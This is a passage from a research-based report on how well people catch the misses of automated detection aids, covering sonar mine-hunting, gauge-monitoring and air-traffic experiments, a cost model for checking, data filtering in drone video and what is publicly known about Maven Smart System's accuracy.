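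The aid had two equally accurate settings that made different errors. The researchers told only half the students the false-alarm rate of the setting they were using.

| | Few false alarms | Many false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mines marked | 39 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Empty images marked | 6 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Unmarked images that contained a mine | 11 of 55 (20%) | 5 of 43 (12%) |
| Accuracy of the aid alone | 83% | 83% |
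| Accuracy of students with the aid | 81% | 82% |

Students without the aid were right 70 per cent of the time in their first block and 84 per cent in a later one. Once they had practised, the aid did not help them. Their sensitivity was significantly worse with the setting that gave many false alarms than in the later block without an aid, and they would have done slightly better by copying the aid's answers. The aid was as accurate as the practised students were without it, so if their errors were independent, an ideal combination of the two would have been right about 90 per cent of the time.

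Telling the students the false-alarm rate did not change how accurately they told mines from other objects, but it did make their criterion steadier. Uninformed students became more willing to report a mine when the aid gave more false alarms, although mines were no more common, while informed students answered in much the same way with both settings. The informed students also trusted the aid more. Knocton and colleagues see this as more appropriate reliance, which is a reasonable interpretation of the steadier criterion.

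Informed students heard that the aid would give false alarms on 12 or 24 per cent of trials, but they heard only that it might detect "fewer" or "more" mines, not how often it would miss one. They therefore could not have worked out how often an unmarked image contained a mine, which was one time in five with one setting and about one in nine with the other. People need this figure to decide how closely to examine an unmarked image.

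Knocton and colleagues do not report how many of the unmarked mines the students found. Each student saw 16 of them, for a total of 1,120 presentations. The students also looked for mines without the aid, so it should have been possible to compare how often they found unmarked mines with how often they found mines unaided, on images of similar difficulty.

In a later mine-detection experiment at Dalhousie, 50 students got advice from an aid and from a supposed human colleague that was actually a computer program. Students whose aid gave many false alarms trusted it about as much as students whose aid missed many mines. Only the second group became more confident in themselves as the session went on. The researchers suggest that these students had found mines the aid had not marked and credited their own skill. If so, some of them were searching beyond the marks, but the published results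 don't include how many mines the students found.

### Trained operators awake for a day

The best sonar evidence from professionals comes from Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025). In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, they tested 36 active-duty US military personnel with formal training in searching sonar data for mines and similar threats. The participants stayed awake for at least 24 hours and searched simulated seabed surveys at 07:00, 18:00, about 00:30 and 07:00 the next morning. They worked without an aid in one of the first two sessions and with one in the other three.

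Each survey contained ten artificial objects of interest. Five were of the main type, which the operator had orders to find, and five were of two other types. The aid drew dashed circles only around possible objects of the main type. The operator accepted or rejected each circle and could also mark objects the aid had not circled. The researchers modelled the aid on systems in service, so they keep its hit rate and false-alarm rate secret.

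While they were alert, the operators found 79.4 per cent of the main targets with the aid and 78.7 per cent without it. They took 103 minutes with the aid and 89 without, although the evidence for a real difference in time was weak. The aid did not reduce false alarms. The detector, which resembled those in service, therefore gave trained operators no measurable help in finding the targets it was built to detect.

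The reason may be that operators looked at real targets the aid had circled and rejected about a fifth of them. A cue can direct an operator to the right patch of seabed, but it will not help much if the hard part is recognising what is there. Hulleman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with faint letters.

Smith and colleagues' main results do not report the targets that the aid missed separately, but their figures allow a rough estimate of how often operators found them. A cued target counted as found only if the operator accepted its circle. Alert operators accepted 78 per cent of the correct circles they saw, so they found at most 78 per cent of the cued targets. They found 79.4 per cent of all targets, so they must have found the targets the aid missed at least as often as the cued ones.

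The estimate for the night sessions depends on the aid's hit rate, which is secret. If the aid cued four of every five targets, which is only a guess, the operators found at least 84 per cent of the uncued ones while alert, 72 per cent after midnight and 69 per cent the next morning. Each figure rests on about one uncued target per person. The figures rule out a collapse like the one among Skitka's students, but only if the guess is about right. If the aid cued nearly every target, there would be so few uncued ones that the totals would give almost no information about them.

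Trained operators who knew the aid was imperfect and had up to three hours for each search apparently kept searching the unmarked seabed. This is encouraging, but each survey contained ten objects, and finding something every ten minutes gives people a reason to keep looking. Real surveys often contain no objects.

The experiment included a second test of uncued targets that Smith and colleagues did not use. Operators were also told to find two other types of object, which the aid never marked. Like the unexpected threats in the cueing experiments with soldiers, these objects were not what the detector was tuned to find. But the hit rate counts only the main type. Comparing how many of the other objects operators found with and without the aid would show whether a detector for one kind of mine makes them miss another.

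Tiredness did not lower the hit rate with the aid, which was 80.5 per cent after midnight and 78.3 per cent the next morning. Smith and colleagues had expected the aid to protect against fatigue, but the tired operators never searched without it, so the results do not show whether it did. The operators also became faster, taking 73 minutes in the last session, perhaps because they had practised or wanted to finish.

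Operators did get worse at judging their own answers. By the last session, their confidence ratings distinguished less well between correct detections and false alarms, mainly because they had become more confident in the false alarms. Commanders use these ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy a possible mine, so this could matter even when operators find the same number of mines.

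### Contacts that the automation fails to handle

There is very little direct evidence on omission errors in sonar. The published results of the mine-hunting experiments do not include a recovery rate, and none of the experiments involved passive sonar, in which the operator also has to follow a contact as it moves.

Air traffic control is a closer comparison for following moving contacts, because controllers also supervise many tracks while software handles some of the work. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had people run a simulated control sector with software that helped them detect conflicts between aircraft. When the software failed to resolve a conflict, participants had to prevent it themselves. Those whose software did less of the work resolved the missed conflicts faster.

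This is consistent with people understanding the situation better when they do more of the work. It also suggests that an aid that points out a possible contact is safer, when it fails, than one that detects, classifies and follows contacts by itself. But speed is only part of the question in sonar. When software misses a conflict between aircraft, the controller can still see each aircraft as a distinct symbol on the screen. A submarine that the software has not detected may be no more than a faint line in the noise, and an operator who is used to receiving finished tracks has to find that line before responding to it.

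## How reliability, rarity and workload change the error rate

When an automated aid is more reliable, people have fewer failures to catch, but they usually catch a smaller share of them. How much smaller depends partly on how rare the failures are and how much else the person has to do. Much of the evidence comes from one flight simulation, the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, in which a person does several cockpit tasks at once on a desktop computer.

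### A steady aid and a changing one

The best-known experiments with the Multi-Attribute Task Battery are in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Over four half-hour sessions, the 40 participants steered with a joystick, switched pumps to keep fuel tanks at the right level, and supervised automation that monitored the gauges.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes the design as used with 24 people. Sixteen times in each ten-minute block, the pointer on one of four gauges drifted away from its normal position. Usually a red light came on and the automation corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. After that the pointer went back to normal, even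 if the person had missed the fault.

Reliability here means the automation's hit rate, the share of malfunctions it caught. For one group it stayed constant, at 87.5 per cent (14 of 16) for half the people and 56.25 per cent (9 of 16) for the rest. For the other group it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes.

In the 1993 experiments, people caught 33 per cent of the aid's failures when its reliability was constant and 82 per cent when its reliability alternated. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people caught about 97 per cent of malfunctions.

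The 1992 report found no significant difference in misses between people with the steady 87.5 per cent aid and people with the steady 56.25 per cent aid. These figures are often cited as proof that people miss more when an aid is more reliable, but the report does not support that claim. Misses depended on whether the aid's reliability changed. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the work of the psychologist Ellen Langer, who argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it and stop revising that view if they keep using the device in the same way. An aid whose reliability keeps changing gives them a reason to keep revising it.

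The steady aid also led to more missed malfunctions when the person's and the aid's detections are counted together. If the 33 and 82 per cent detection rates apply equally at both levels of reliability, people with the steady 87.5 per cent aid let through about 1.3 of the 16 malfunctions in each block, while people with the alternating aid let through about 0.8. The alternating aid caught only 72 per cent on average, but its users were watchful enough to more than make up the difference.

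For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off without warning, so it flagged none of the 16 malfunctions in a block. People who had worked with an aid of constant reliability improved, but they still did worse than people who had worked with one whose reliability varied.

The instructions may have lowered everyone's scores. The experimenters told participants to focus on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated, but also warned them that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed. Participants who rarely looked at the gauges were therefore partly following instructions. Both groups had the same instructions, though, so the instructions cannot explain the gap between the groups.

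### Whether people miss more of a better aid's failures

Other experiments do find an effect of reliability itself. May, Molloy and Parasuraman reported in 1993 that people detected a smaller share of the automation's failures the more reliable it was.

Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson repeated the gauge experiment with 24 people and an eye tracker. They summarise the results in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, a chapter of *Human Error, Safety and Systems Development* (2004). People whose aid was a steady 87.5 per cent reliable caught a smaller share of its failures than any other group, including people whose aid was a steady 56.25 per cent reliable. The 87.5 per cent group also looked at the gauges less.

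Unlike the 1992 report, the replication found a difference between the two steady aids. Both experiments had only about six people with each steady aid, so either could easily have missed a real difference or exaggerated one. On balance, the evidence, including May's result, favours an effect of reliability, although its size is uncertain.

Something similar happens when an aid recommends a decision. In 2007 Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Parasuraman had people match friendly units to enemy targets in a simulated command post, with aids that were right 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Wrong recommendations reduced people's accuracy more when they came from the more reliable aid. These were commission errors, but they may have much the same cause as omission errors.

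### The point at which an aid stops helping

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon pooled 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids and estimated how an aid's reliability affects performance compared with having no aid. People tended to do better with the aid when its reliability was above about 70 per cent, and worse when it was below. This figure refers to the aid's overall reliability, which a false alarm can reduce as much as a miss, whereas the 70 per cent that See and colleagues proposed for radar cueing was a minimum hit rate.

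The estimate of 70 per cent has an error of about 14 percentage points either way, so the true crossover could be anywhere from 56 to 84 per cent. If an aid has equal miss and false-alarm rates, its d′ is 2 × z(reliability), or 0.3 at 56 per cent, 1.05 at 70 per cent and 2.0 at 84 per cent. An aid at the bottom of the range is little better than chance, and one at the top is about as good as the practised students who looked for mines in sonar images. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), which Wickens co-wrote, puts the crossover at about 75 per cent, or a d′ of 1.35.

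There is probably no single level of reliability below which an aid becomes worse than none, because the harm it does depends on the situation. Wickens and colleagues gave some drone pilots alerts that were 60 per cent reliable. While inspecting a target, these pilots detected far fewer system failures than pilots without alerts. When they were only flying, all groups detected every failure, and the pilots with unreliable alerts responded in about 3 seconds, compared with about 7 for pilots without alerts.

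The 2007 study reports that people may keep depending on an aid below the threshold even when they would do better without it. Wickens and Dixon found that reliability mattered more when workload was high, and inferred that busy people choose to depend on a poor aid because they have no attention to spare.

Like See and colleagues' rule, the crossover concerns only total performance, not how many of the aid's misses people catch.

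### A single failure in half an hour

In the gauge experiments, reliability and rarity changed together, because the more reliable aid failed twice in ten minutes and the less reliable one seven times. Even two failures in ten minutes is a far higher rate than most operators see. If equipment develops one fault a week and its aid handles 99 of every 100, the aid will miss a fault about once every two years.

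Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, made the test somewhat more realistic by having the automation fail once in a 30-minute session. About half the people who also had to steer and manage fuel noticed the failure. Fewer noticed it when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten.

The timing effect appeared in busy people and also in people who had only a simple monitoring task, but not in those who had only the more complex gauge task. People often get worse at dull monitoring tasks over time, and a complex display may hold their attention better than a simple one. Rare failures are therefore hard to catch both because people attend to other things and because they tire of watching for something that seldom happens.

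Many researchers expect people to miss the first failure of a reliable aid more often than later ones, because until then they have no evidence that it can fail. The evidence for this "first-failure effect" is mixed. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had people watch simulated air traffic for two hours. Half had an aid that warned of conflicts but failed to flag one early in the session and one late. People with the aid responded more slowly than unaided people to the early conflict but not to the late one. This looks like a first-failure effect, but only in response speed.

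The gauge experiments point the other way. People with a steady aid met either 20 or 70 unannounced failures before the experimenters switched it off, and they kept missing most of them, so meeting one failure clearly did not stop the misses. But a failure can change a person's behaviour only if the person notices it. Participants got no signal when they missed one, so anyone who seldom looked at the gauges would have seen few failures and thought the aid was better than it was. Similarly, an image analyst may never learn that an unmarked photograph contained a launcher.

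Noticing a failure makes people more careful, but perhaps not for long. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) examined how people oversee AI agents, programs that carry out tasks such as writing code. Participants caught more hidden defects when these came straight after an obvious failure, but the advantage shrank if the agent did even one task correctly in between. If this holds more widely, how recently the last failure happened matters more than the failure itself.

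### When watching is the only job

When monitoring was their only task, people in the 1993 gauge experiments caught nearly every malfunction, whether the aid's reliability was steady or changing. Thackray and Touchstone began their study out of concern that controllers would come to rely on such aids and lose the ability to catch the aids' failures. They found little evidence of this among participants who also had only one task. Over the whole session, those with the aid detected conflicts as well as those without it.

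These results fit the idea that tasks compete for attention. A person with no other task gives up almost nothing by checking, but a person who is also steering loses some control of the aircraft each time they look away.

When the drone pilots had to inspect a target instead of only flying, the detection rate fell by 8 percentage points among those without an aid and by 42 to 58 points among those with imperfect aids. Neither high workload nor an imperfect aid alone therefore caused most of the misses. Designers should be wary of tests in which operators only supervise an aid, because these tests will probably overstate how well operators catch the aid's misses when they have other work to do.

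Even so, a person whose only job is to watch may not stay reliable for a whole shift. Thackray and Touchstone's session lasted two hours, and the gauge sessions lasted half an hour. Molloy and Parasuraman found that performance declined within 30 minutes on a simple task that people did alone.

### When it pays not to look

When an aid is very reliable and a person has other work to do, checking the aid constantly would be a waste, but someone who checks it only now and then will sometimes miss a failure. In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that such a miss does not prove complacency, because even a person who divides their attention perfectly can't look everywhere at once and will miss some failures. To show complacency, a researcher has to know how often the person should have looked. Moray calls people who look as often as they should "eutectic" and people who look more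 often than they should "sceptical".

The argument can be put as a rule. Let p be the chance that a look will reveal a failure the aid did not announce, L the cost of missing that failure, and k the cost of looking, which is mostly the harm to other tasks. A look is worth it when

p × L > k

In the gauge experiment, each failure stayed visible for ten seconds, so a person who looked every ten seconds could have caught all of them. That rate gives 60 looks per block, so the chance that a given look would reveal a failure is the number of unannounced failures in the block divided by 60.

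| | Unannounced failures per block | Chance that a look reveals one | Looking pays if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 16 | 1 in 3.75 | 3.75 looks |
| Aid that catches 56.25% | 7 | 1 in 8.6 | 8.6 looks |
| Aid that catches 87.5% | 2 | 1 in 30 | 30 looks |

Suppose someone considers missing a failure as bad as making 20 looks. With the worse aid, their best choice is to look every ten seconds, and they catch all seven failures. With the better aid, their best choice is not to look at all, and they miss both failures. Their recovery rate falls from 100 per cent to zero, but they are better off with the better aid, because the two misses are as bad as 40 looks and constant checking would have taken 60.

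With the worse aid, this person has to look as often as they would with no aid. If missing a failure were as bad as having to look 100 times, neither aid would let them look less often.

This is a simplification, because people don't look at regular intervals and may glance at an out-of-place pointer without noticing it. But it shows why even sensible people miss more as reliability rises, and why misses nearly disappear when watching is the only job and k is close to zero.

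The rule does not explain all the results. It predicts that people with the steady 56.25 per cent aid would check more than people with the steady 87.5 per cent aid, but the 1992 report found no significant difference in what they caught. It also predicts that the 56.25 per cent group would check more than people with the alternating aid, which failed less often on average, but the 56.25 per cent group caught much less. The steady groups probably had a poor idea of p, since people who seldom check have little chance to learn how often the aid fails, so they may have been acting sensibly on a wrong estimate.

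In the follow-up study *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour* (2004), Bagheri and Jamieson told people how the automation's reliability depended on the context. People with a steady, highly reliable aid then caught significantly more of its failures, apparently because they spread their attention more efficiently. This supports the idea that wrong estimates of p were part of the problem.

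### Setting the standard

Bagheri and Jamieson tried to supply the standard that Moray asked for with a sampling model. They measured how performance on each of the three tasks fell as people looked at it less often, then calculated how often to look at each one to minimize the total cost. The best strategy was to look at the steering display every 1.5 seconds, the gauges every 4.3 seconds and the fuel display every 8.5 seconds. These intervals were almost the same at both levels of reliability.

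The rule implies fewer looks at a better aid, and the model differs because of how it counts misses. Bagheri and Jamieson scored misses as the percentage of the aid's failures that a person missed, so missing two out of two was as bad as missing seven out of seven. Each failure of the better aid therefore counted three and a half times as much as a failure of the worse one. This choice is defensible because they had told participants that the three tasks were equally important. But someone who thinks that every missed failure does the same harm would set a lower standard for the better aid.

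People with the steady 87.5 per cent aid looked at the gauges too seldom by the model's standard. This shortfall grew over the first three blocks and then shrank, and by the eighth block they were looking about as efficiently as the other groups. Bagheri and Jamieson take this as evidence against complacency, which should get worse the longer people work with a reliable aid. Perhaps the people were still learning how to divide their attention. They continued to catch fewer failures than the other groups, so counting only misses would not have revealed the improvement.

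According to the model, a person who looked at the gauges every 4.3 seconds would catch almost every malfunction without any aid and still do the other tasks nearly perfectly, so an aid that people have to check that often is hardly worth having.

Moray's argument should make researchers slower to blame operators, but it shouldn't reassure employers much, because the rule balances the consequences for the operator. An analyst spends effort on every extra look, while the harm from a missed launcher falls mostly on other people. If the analyst's estimate of L is lower than the commander's, the analyst will look too seldom by the commander's standard without being careless or lazy.

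### Experiments with current AI assistants

Newer experiments test whether people can correct AI systems that answer questions and check facts. They generally compare the questions an AI got right with the ones it got wrong.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that on tutoring questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its suggestions made more errors than people who saw none. Knowing the job helped only a little. When people saw the AI's answer without an explanation, tutors got 66 per cent of these questions wrong and online workers got 76 per cent wrong.

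In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked facts with several forms of AI assistance in cases where the AI was not very confident. The forms that helped most when the AI was right did the most harm when it was wrong, so they did not raise overall accuracy.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a form of help called Top-2 on 122 questions where the AI was unsure. It raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where the AI was wrong. Weighted by the number of questions, these figures imply an average gain of about 10 points, even though the AI had answered only 46 of the 122 questions (38 per cent) correctly, far below Wickens and Dixon's crossover. The questions were hard for people too, which leaves more room for even a poor aid to help.

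All three experiments compare right and wrong answers from one AI without varying how often it is right, so they cannot show whether people catch a smaller share of errors as AI improves. McCarley's 2025 experiment did vary reliability, but its aid was simulated, and people's shortfall with the best aid came partly from overruling it when they should not have.

People's own accounts of overseeing AI agents fit Moray's rule. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* checked less when little was at stake, when time was short, and when the agent had produced too much unfamiliar code to inspect efficiently. Low stakes reduce L, and the other two raise k. But long or unfamiliar code may also be more likely to contain a defect, so p may rise just when people check less.

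## What changes when the machine removes data instead of marking it

In the experiments so far, the targets that the aid missed were still in the gauges, radar image or strip of seabed in front of the person. Armed forces now collect far more video and imagery than anyone can watch, and much of what their detectors don't flag may never reach a person. The harm from this depends on how many targets the detector misses and how much of the unflagged data people would otherwise have looked at.

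### The cost of removing data

Suppose a detector misses a share m of all targets, and people recover a share r of those misses. The share of targets that the detector misses and nobody recovers is

loss = m × (1 − r)

To recover a target, someone has to look at the data that contain it and then notice it, so

r = f × s

where f is the share of the unflagged data that anyone looks at, and s is the chance that a person who looks at a target there sees it. Filtering sets f to zero. The recovery rate is then zero too, however alert or well trained the person is, and the loss is simply m. It is a little unfair to call the result the analyst's omission error, since the analyst never had a chance to catch the target. Whoever decided to withhold the data made that choice.

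The loss from filtering exceeds the loss from marking by m × r. This difference represents the targets that people would have recovered if they had still been able to look.

People can nevertheless find many more targets with a filter than without a detector. Suppose unaided analysts can watch a share C of the video and see a share h of the targets in what they watch, so they find C × h of all targets. With a filter that has a miss rate of m, they find (1 − m) × h, provided that they have time to check everything it flags and are as good at judging it. They therefore find more targets with the filter whenever the detector's hit rate, 1 − m, is higher than C. For example, analysts who can watch only half the video find more targets with a filter that misses four in ten than without one.

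### A thousand hours of video

In an invented example, a team has 1,000 hours of drone video containing 100 events that matter, and 100 analyst-hours to watch it. Without a detector, the analysts watch a tenth of the video, which contains about ten of the events. If they notice 80 per cent of those, they find about eight.

Now a detector flags 40 hours of video, which contain 90 of the events. The analysts watch all 40 hours and confirm 95 per cent of those events, or 85.5 on average. They spend their other 60 hours on the 960 hours that the detector did not flag, so they watch only 6 per cent of that video. They notice half of the events in the part they watch, since people search less carefully when an aid has marked nothing. The detector's ten misses are all in the unflagged video, and the analysts find 0.3 of them on average.

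| | Hours watched | Found among events the detector flags | Found among events it misses | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours, no detector | 100 of any kind | 7.2 of 90 | 0.8 of 10 | 8 of 100 |
| 1,000 hours, detector marks video | 40 flagged, 60 unflagged | 85.5 of 90 | 0.3 of 10 | 86 of 100 |
| 1,000 hours, detector removes the rest | 40 flagged | 85.5 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 85.5 of 100 |
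| 10,000 hours, no detector | 100 of any kind | 7.2 of 900 | 0.8 of 100 | 8 of 1,000 |
| 10,000 hours, detector marks or removes | 100 flagged | 214 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 214 of 1,000 |

The detector raises the number of events found from eight to 86. Analysts find only 3 per cent of the ten events it misses, or 0.3 on average, mostly because there is so much video to search. They would find 0.5 if they searched the unflagged hours as carefully as they search without a detector. Removing the unflagged video loses about a third of one event.

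Then the sensors collect ten times as much video, and the number of analysts stays the same. The detector now flags 400 hours, four times what the analysts can watch. They spend all their time on flagged video and find about 214 of the 1,000 events. Nobody opens any of the 9,600 unflagged hours, so the recovery rate is zero although nobody has hidden them. In this example, this happens once the sensors collect 2,500 hours of video, because the flagged video then fills the analysts' time.

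The analysts would be right to work this way. An hour of flagged video yields about 2.1 confirmed events, and an hour of unflagged video yields 0.005. By the checking rule that follows from Moray and Inagaki's argument, moving an hour from flagged to unflagged video would make sense only if an event the detector missed were worth about 400 times as much as one it flagged.

With 10,000 hours of video, 675 of the lost events are in flagged video that nobody had time to watch, and only 100 are the detector's misses. A manager could clear the backlog by raising the detector's threshold until it flagged only 100 hours. The analysts would find more than 214 events if the highest scores pointed most reliably to real events. But the events in the rest of the backlog would become detector misses, and the screen would no longer show anything waiting to be watched.

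Filtering does much more harm when people have time to look at all the data. If the team had 1,000 analyst-hours for the original 1,000 hours of video, it would find five of the ten targets the detector missed, even if analysts caught only half of the targets they watched. With a filter, it would find none of them. A sonar operator with one strip of seabed, or a crew with one radar display, is closer to this situation than an intelligence agency with thousands of hours of video is. Filtering is therefore most tempting and least harmful where there is too much data. When a single operator watches a single feed, it removes a working check on the detector's misses.

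### When the detector and the analyst miss the same things

So far the ten missed events have been ordinary ones. In practice a detector's misses have something in common, and the harm from removing them depends on whether people also find those events hard to spot. Suppose analysts who watched all the video would find 80 of the 100 events. The detector misses ten events in each row of this table, but the kind of event it misses differs from row to row.

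| Events the detector misses | Found by analysts among the 90 it flags | Found by analysts among the ten it misses | Events lost by removing unflagged video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones that people also find hard | 78 | 2 | 2 |
| No particular kind | 72 | 8 | 8 |
| A kind that people find easy | 71 | 9 | 9 |

If a vehicle is half hidden under trees, filtering out the video loses little, because the analyst would probably have missed the vehicle anyway. Readers would probably have missed several of the unmarked cancers in the mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues even without the detector.

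The last row is the most dangerous of the three, though it looks only slightly worse than the one above it. If the ten missed events are all of one kind, such as launchers with a new canopy that any analyst would recognise, the detector still has an overall hit rate of 90 per cent but finds none of those launchers. An enemy can make the problem worse by fitting the canopy to every launcher it has. Analysts watching marked video would eventually come across one by chance, but filtered video would not show them any, and their record of confirmed detections would look as good as before.

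A team with a record of only the flagged items can count how many flags were right and how many were false alarms. It cannot calculate the hit rate, because the targets the detector missed are in the data that nobody looks at. The detector can therefore get steadily worse at finding targets while the share of its flags that are correct stays the same.

### What no experiment has tested

Designers of military aids have long expected them to filter data. In 1997 See and colleagues wrote that cueing devices would help aircrews both by filtering large volumes of imagery and by pointing to regions of interest. Their radar experiment tested only the pointing, because the whole image stayed on the screen.

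A recent experiment on military automation bias also left the target in view. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point a target to identify, then advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and then a chance to change their answer. Compared with members of the public of similar age and education, the cadets were better at judging when to follow the algorithm. This is encouraging about commission errors but has little bearing on filtering, which removes the object a person would need to judge.

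No experiment is needed to show that a filter reduces the recovery rate to zero, since that follows from what a filter does. Any claim about how people behave around a filter, however, is extrapolation. In laboratory experiments, people given marks searched the rest of a display less, but they could search a whole display in seconds or minutes. We can't infer from those results how often an analyst with a queue of flagged clips and a huge archive would open the archive, or how months of judging only clips picked out by a machine would affect the analyst. The analyst might plausibly lose some skill at finding targets in ordinary scenes, or come to expect a target in every clip and accept too many, but the experiments on marks don't establish either effect.

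### What Maven Smart System shows its users

The best-known military system of this kind is Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 because its drones were recording video faster than analysts could watch it. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. It draws partly on unpublished documents from Palantir, the main contractor.

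Computer-vision models search drone video and satellite images for possible targets and mark them with yellow boxes on the user's screen. A user can select a detection, compare the available weapons by time, distance and fuel, order a strike and watch the result, all in the same software. Analysts are still responsible for reviewing the models' labels.

On a single video feed, the system marks what it detects with a yellow box, and an attentive user can still see whatever else is in the picture. Across everything the system collects, it probably works more like a filter. In 2024 the version used by US Central Command drew on 179 data sources, and users were meant to concentrate on the objects that the AI had flagged. Someone who starts from a detection and opens the video behind it will not open the video with no detections. A blank patch on the system's map could mean that nothing is there,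 that the models missed something or that no sensor has covered the area, and a commander would need to know which.

In many cases nobody would have watched the video anyway. CSIS reports that drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes recorded around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar said that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the company's satellite images. For that material f was already close to zero, so a detector that finds some of the targets is a clear gain.

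The gain is smaller where the system replaces people who did look. The worked example assumed 60 spare hours for unflagged video, and an organisation that uses the time it saves to cut staff will not have those hours. During exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people, where the earlier cell had more than 2,000. Many of those 2,000 were probably gathering and moving data instead of watching video, so the number of people watching probably fell by less than the total staff did.

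Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. Having one platform makes it easier to check a detection against another sensor, but it may also leave people fewer separate ways to stumble on a target that the platform's detectors missed.

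Not all imagery goes through a detector first. Shelby Pierson used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which studies satellite and aerial images for the US government. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) reports that, as of January 2026, NGA analysts and others still searched most imagery by hand. Where the military adopted Maven, analysts moved from scanning everything to supervising the software. Pierson thinks the change has been far too slow and that machines should make the first pass, leaving people to judge what the machines find.

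Some of the obstacles Pierson describes are also reasons for caution about letting a detector screen images first. Opponents modify and disguise their equipment, so a detector trained on old images can go out of date quickly. Secrecy rules often keep developers from the images they need for retraining, and approval procedures prevent changes to a model while conditions change. Under these conditions, a detector would miss a whole kind of target that analysts could recognise. Pierson also finds little official guidance on how analysts should handle a model's confidence scores or errors.

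### A second filter for the detections

Even the flagged material is now more than people can review. Defense One (2025), a US defence news site, quoted an NGA fact sheet on "the near tripling" of the geospatial data reaching the agency's analysts. The agency's director, Frank Whitworth, said it was using AI to help sift through millions of detections a day, according to MeriTalk (2025), a government technology news site.

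In the worked example, the tenfold increase in video produces a million detections. At ten seconds each, checking them would take about 2,800 hours, or roughly 350 eight-hour shifts with no breaks. Software that sifts the detections is a natural response, but it adds a second place where a target can be lost. If the first detector finds 90 per cent of targets and the second program passes on 90 per cent of those, analysts can see at most 81 per cent, so the loss nearly doubles from 10 to 19 per cent. The added loss would be smaller if the second program mostly dropped faint detections that analysts would have rejected too.

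Language models may add another layer. According to CSIS, a former chief technology officer of Maven at NGA told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time. A model that works from detections can identify five trucks as a convoy, but it can't identify a launcher that the vision software left out unless the launcher's absence makes the pattern look odd.

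### What is known about the detectors' accuracy

The most often quoted figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg article by Manson. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, whose score fell to around 30 per cent or less in snow. It isn't clear from these figures how often Maven failed to put a box on a tank rather than mislabelling it, so they are at best a rough guide to its hit rate.

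If we treat them as hit rates anyway, the simple rule for filters applies. Analysts who could watch more than 60 per cent of the imagery would find more tanks by watching it themselves, and in snow the threshold would be about 30 per cent. Analysts with far more video than time would still do better with the software, even in snow, as long as it flagged no more than they could watch.

The figures are also old, and CSIS says that by all accounts Maven has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024. On its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* page, NGA credits Maven with improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate there. That phrase could describe a model that beats people on clear images of common vehicles but does badly on rare ones.

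*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a journalist's investigation into Maven's early use in Somalia, found no evidence that the software had made strikes more accurate or reduced harm to civilians. The monitoring group Airwars published the same investigation as *Maven's dawn*. The rise in deaths alone doesn't show that the detector performed badly, because civilian deaths can also rise when a force carries out more strikes or changes its rules. The investigation also gives no evidence of how many targets nobody saw, which is a different failure from striking the wrong people.

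As of late 2026, there seem to be no public figures on how many targets Maven's current models miss, for which kinds of object, with which sensors or in what weather. The public also can't tell how much unflagged video analysts open, how long the military keeps it, or whether any drone or satellite sends down only what its own software has flagged. The last two matter a great deal because someone who learns of a launcher from another source can look for it in stored video, but not if the system deleted the video or never transmitted it. There are good reasons to keep some of this secret, since an enemy who knew which vehicles the detector missed would use them, but the secrecy prevents outsiders from putting real numbers into the formula for the loss.

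### The attack on the USS Stark

An official inquiry would be good evidence that this failure occurs in combat if it found that the sensor data showed a threat while the crew waited for an alert that never came. The attack on the frigate USS Stark looks like a possible case. On 17 May 1987, in the Persian Gulf, an Iraqi Mirage fighter hit the ship with two Exocet missiles and killed 37 of the crew. The Stark's radar had been following the aircraft, but the ship never fired a weapon.

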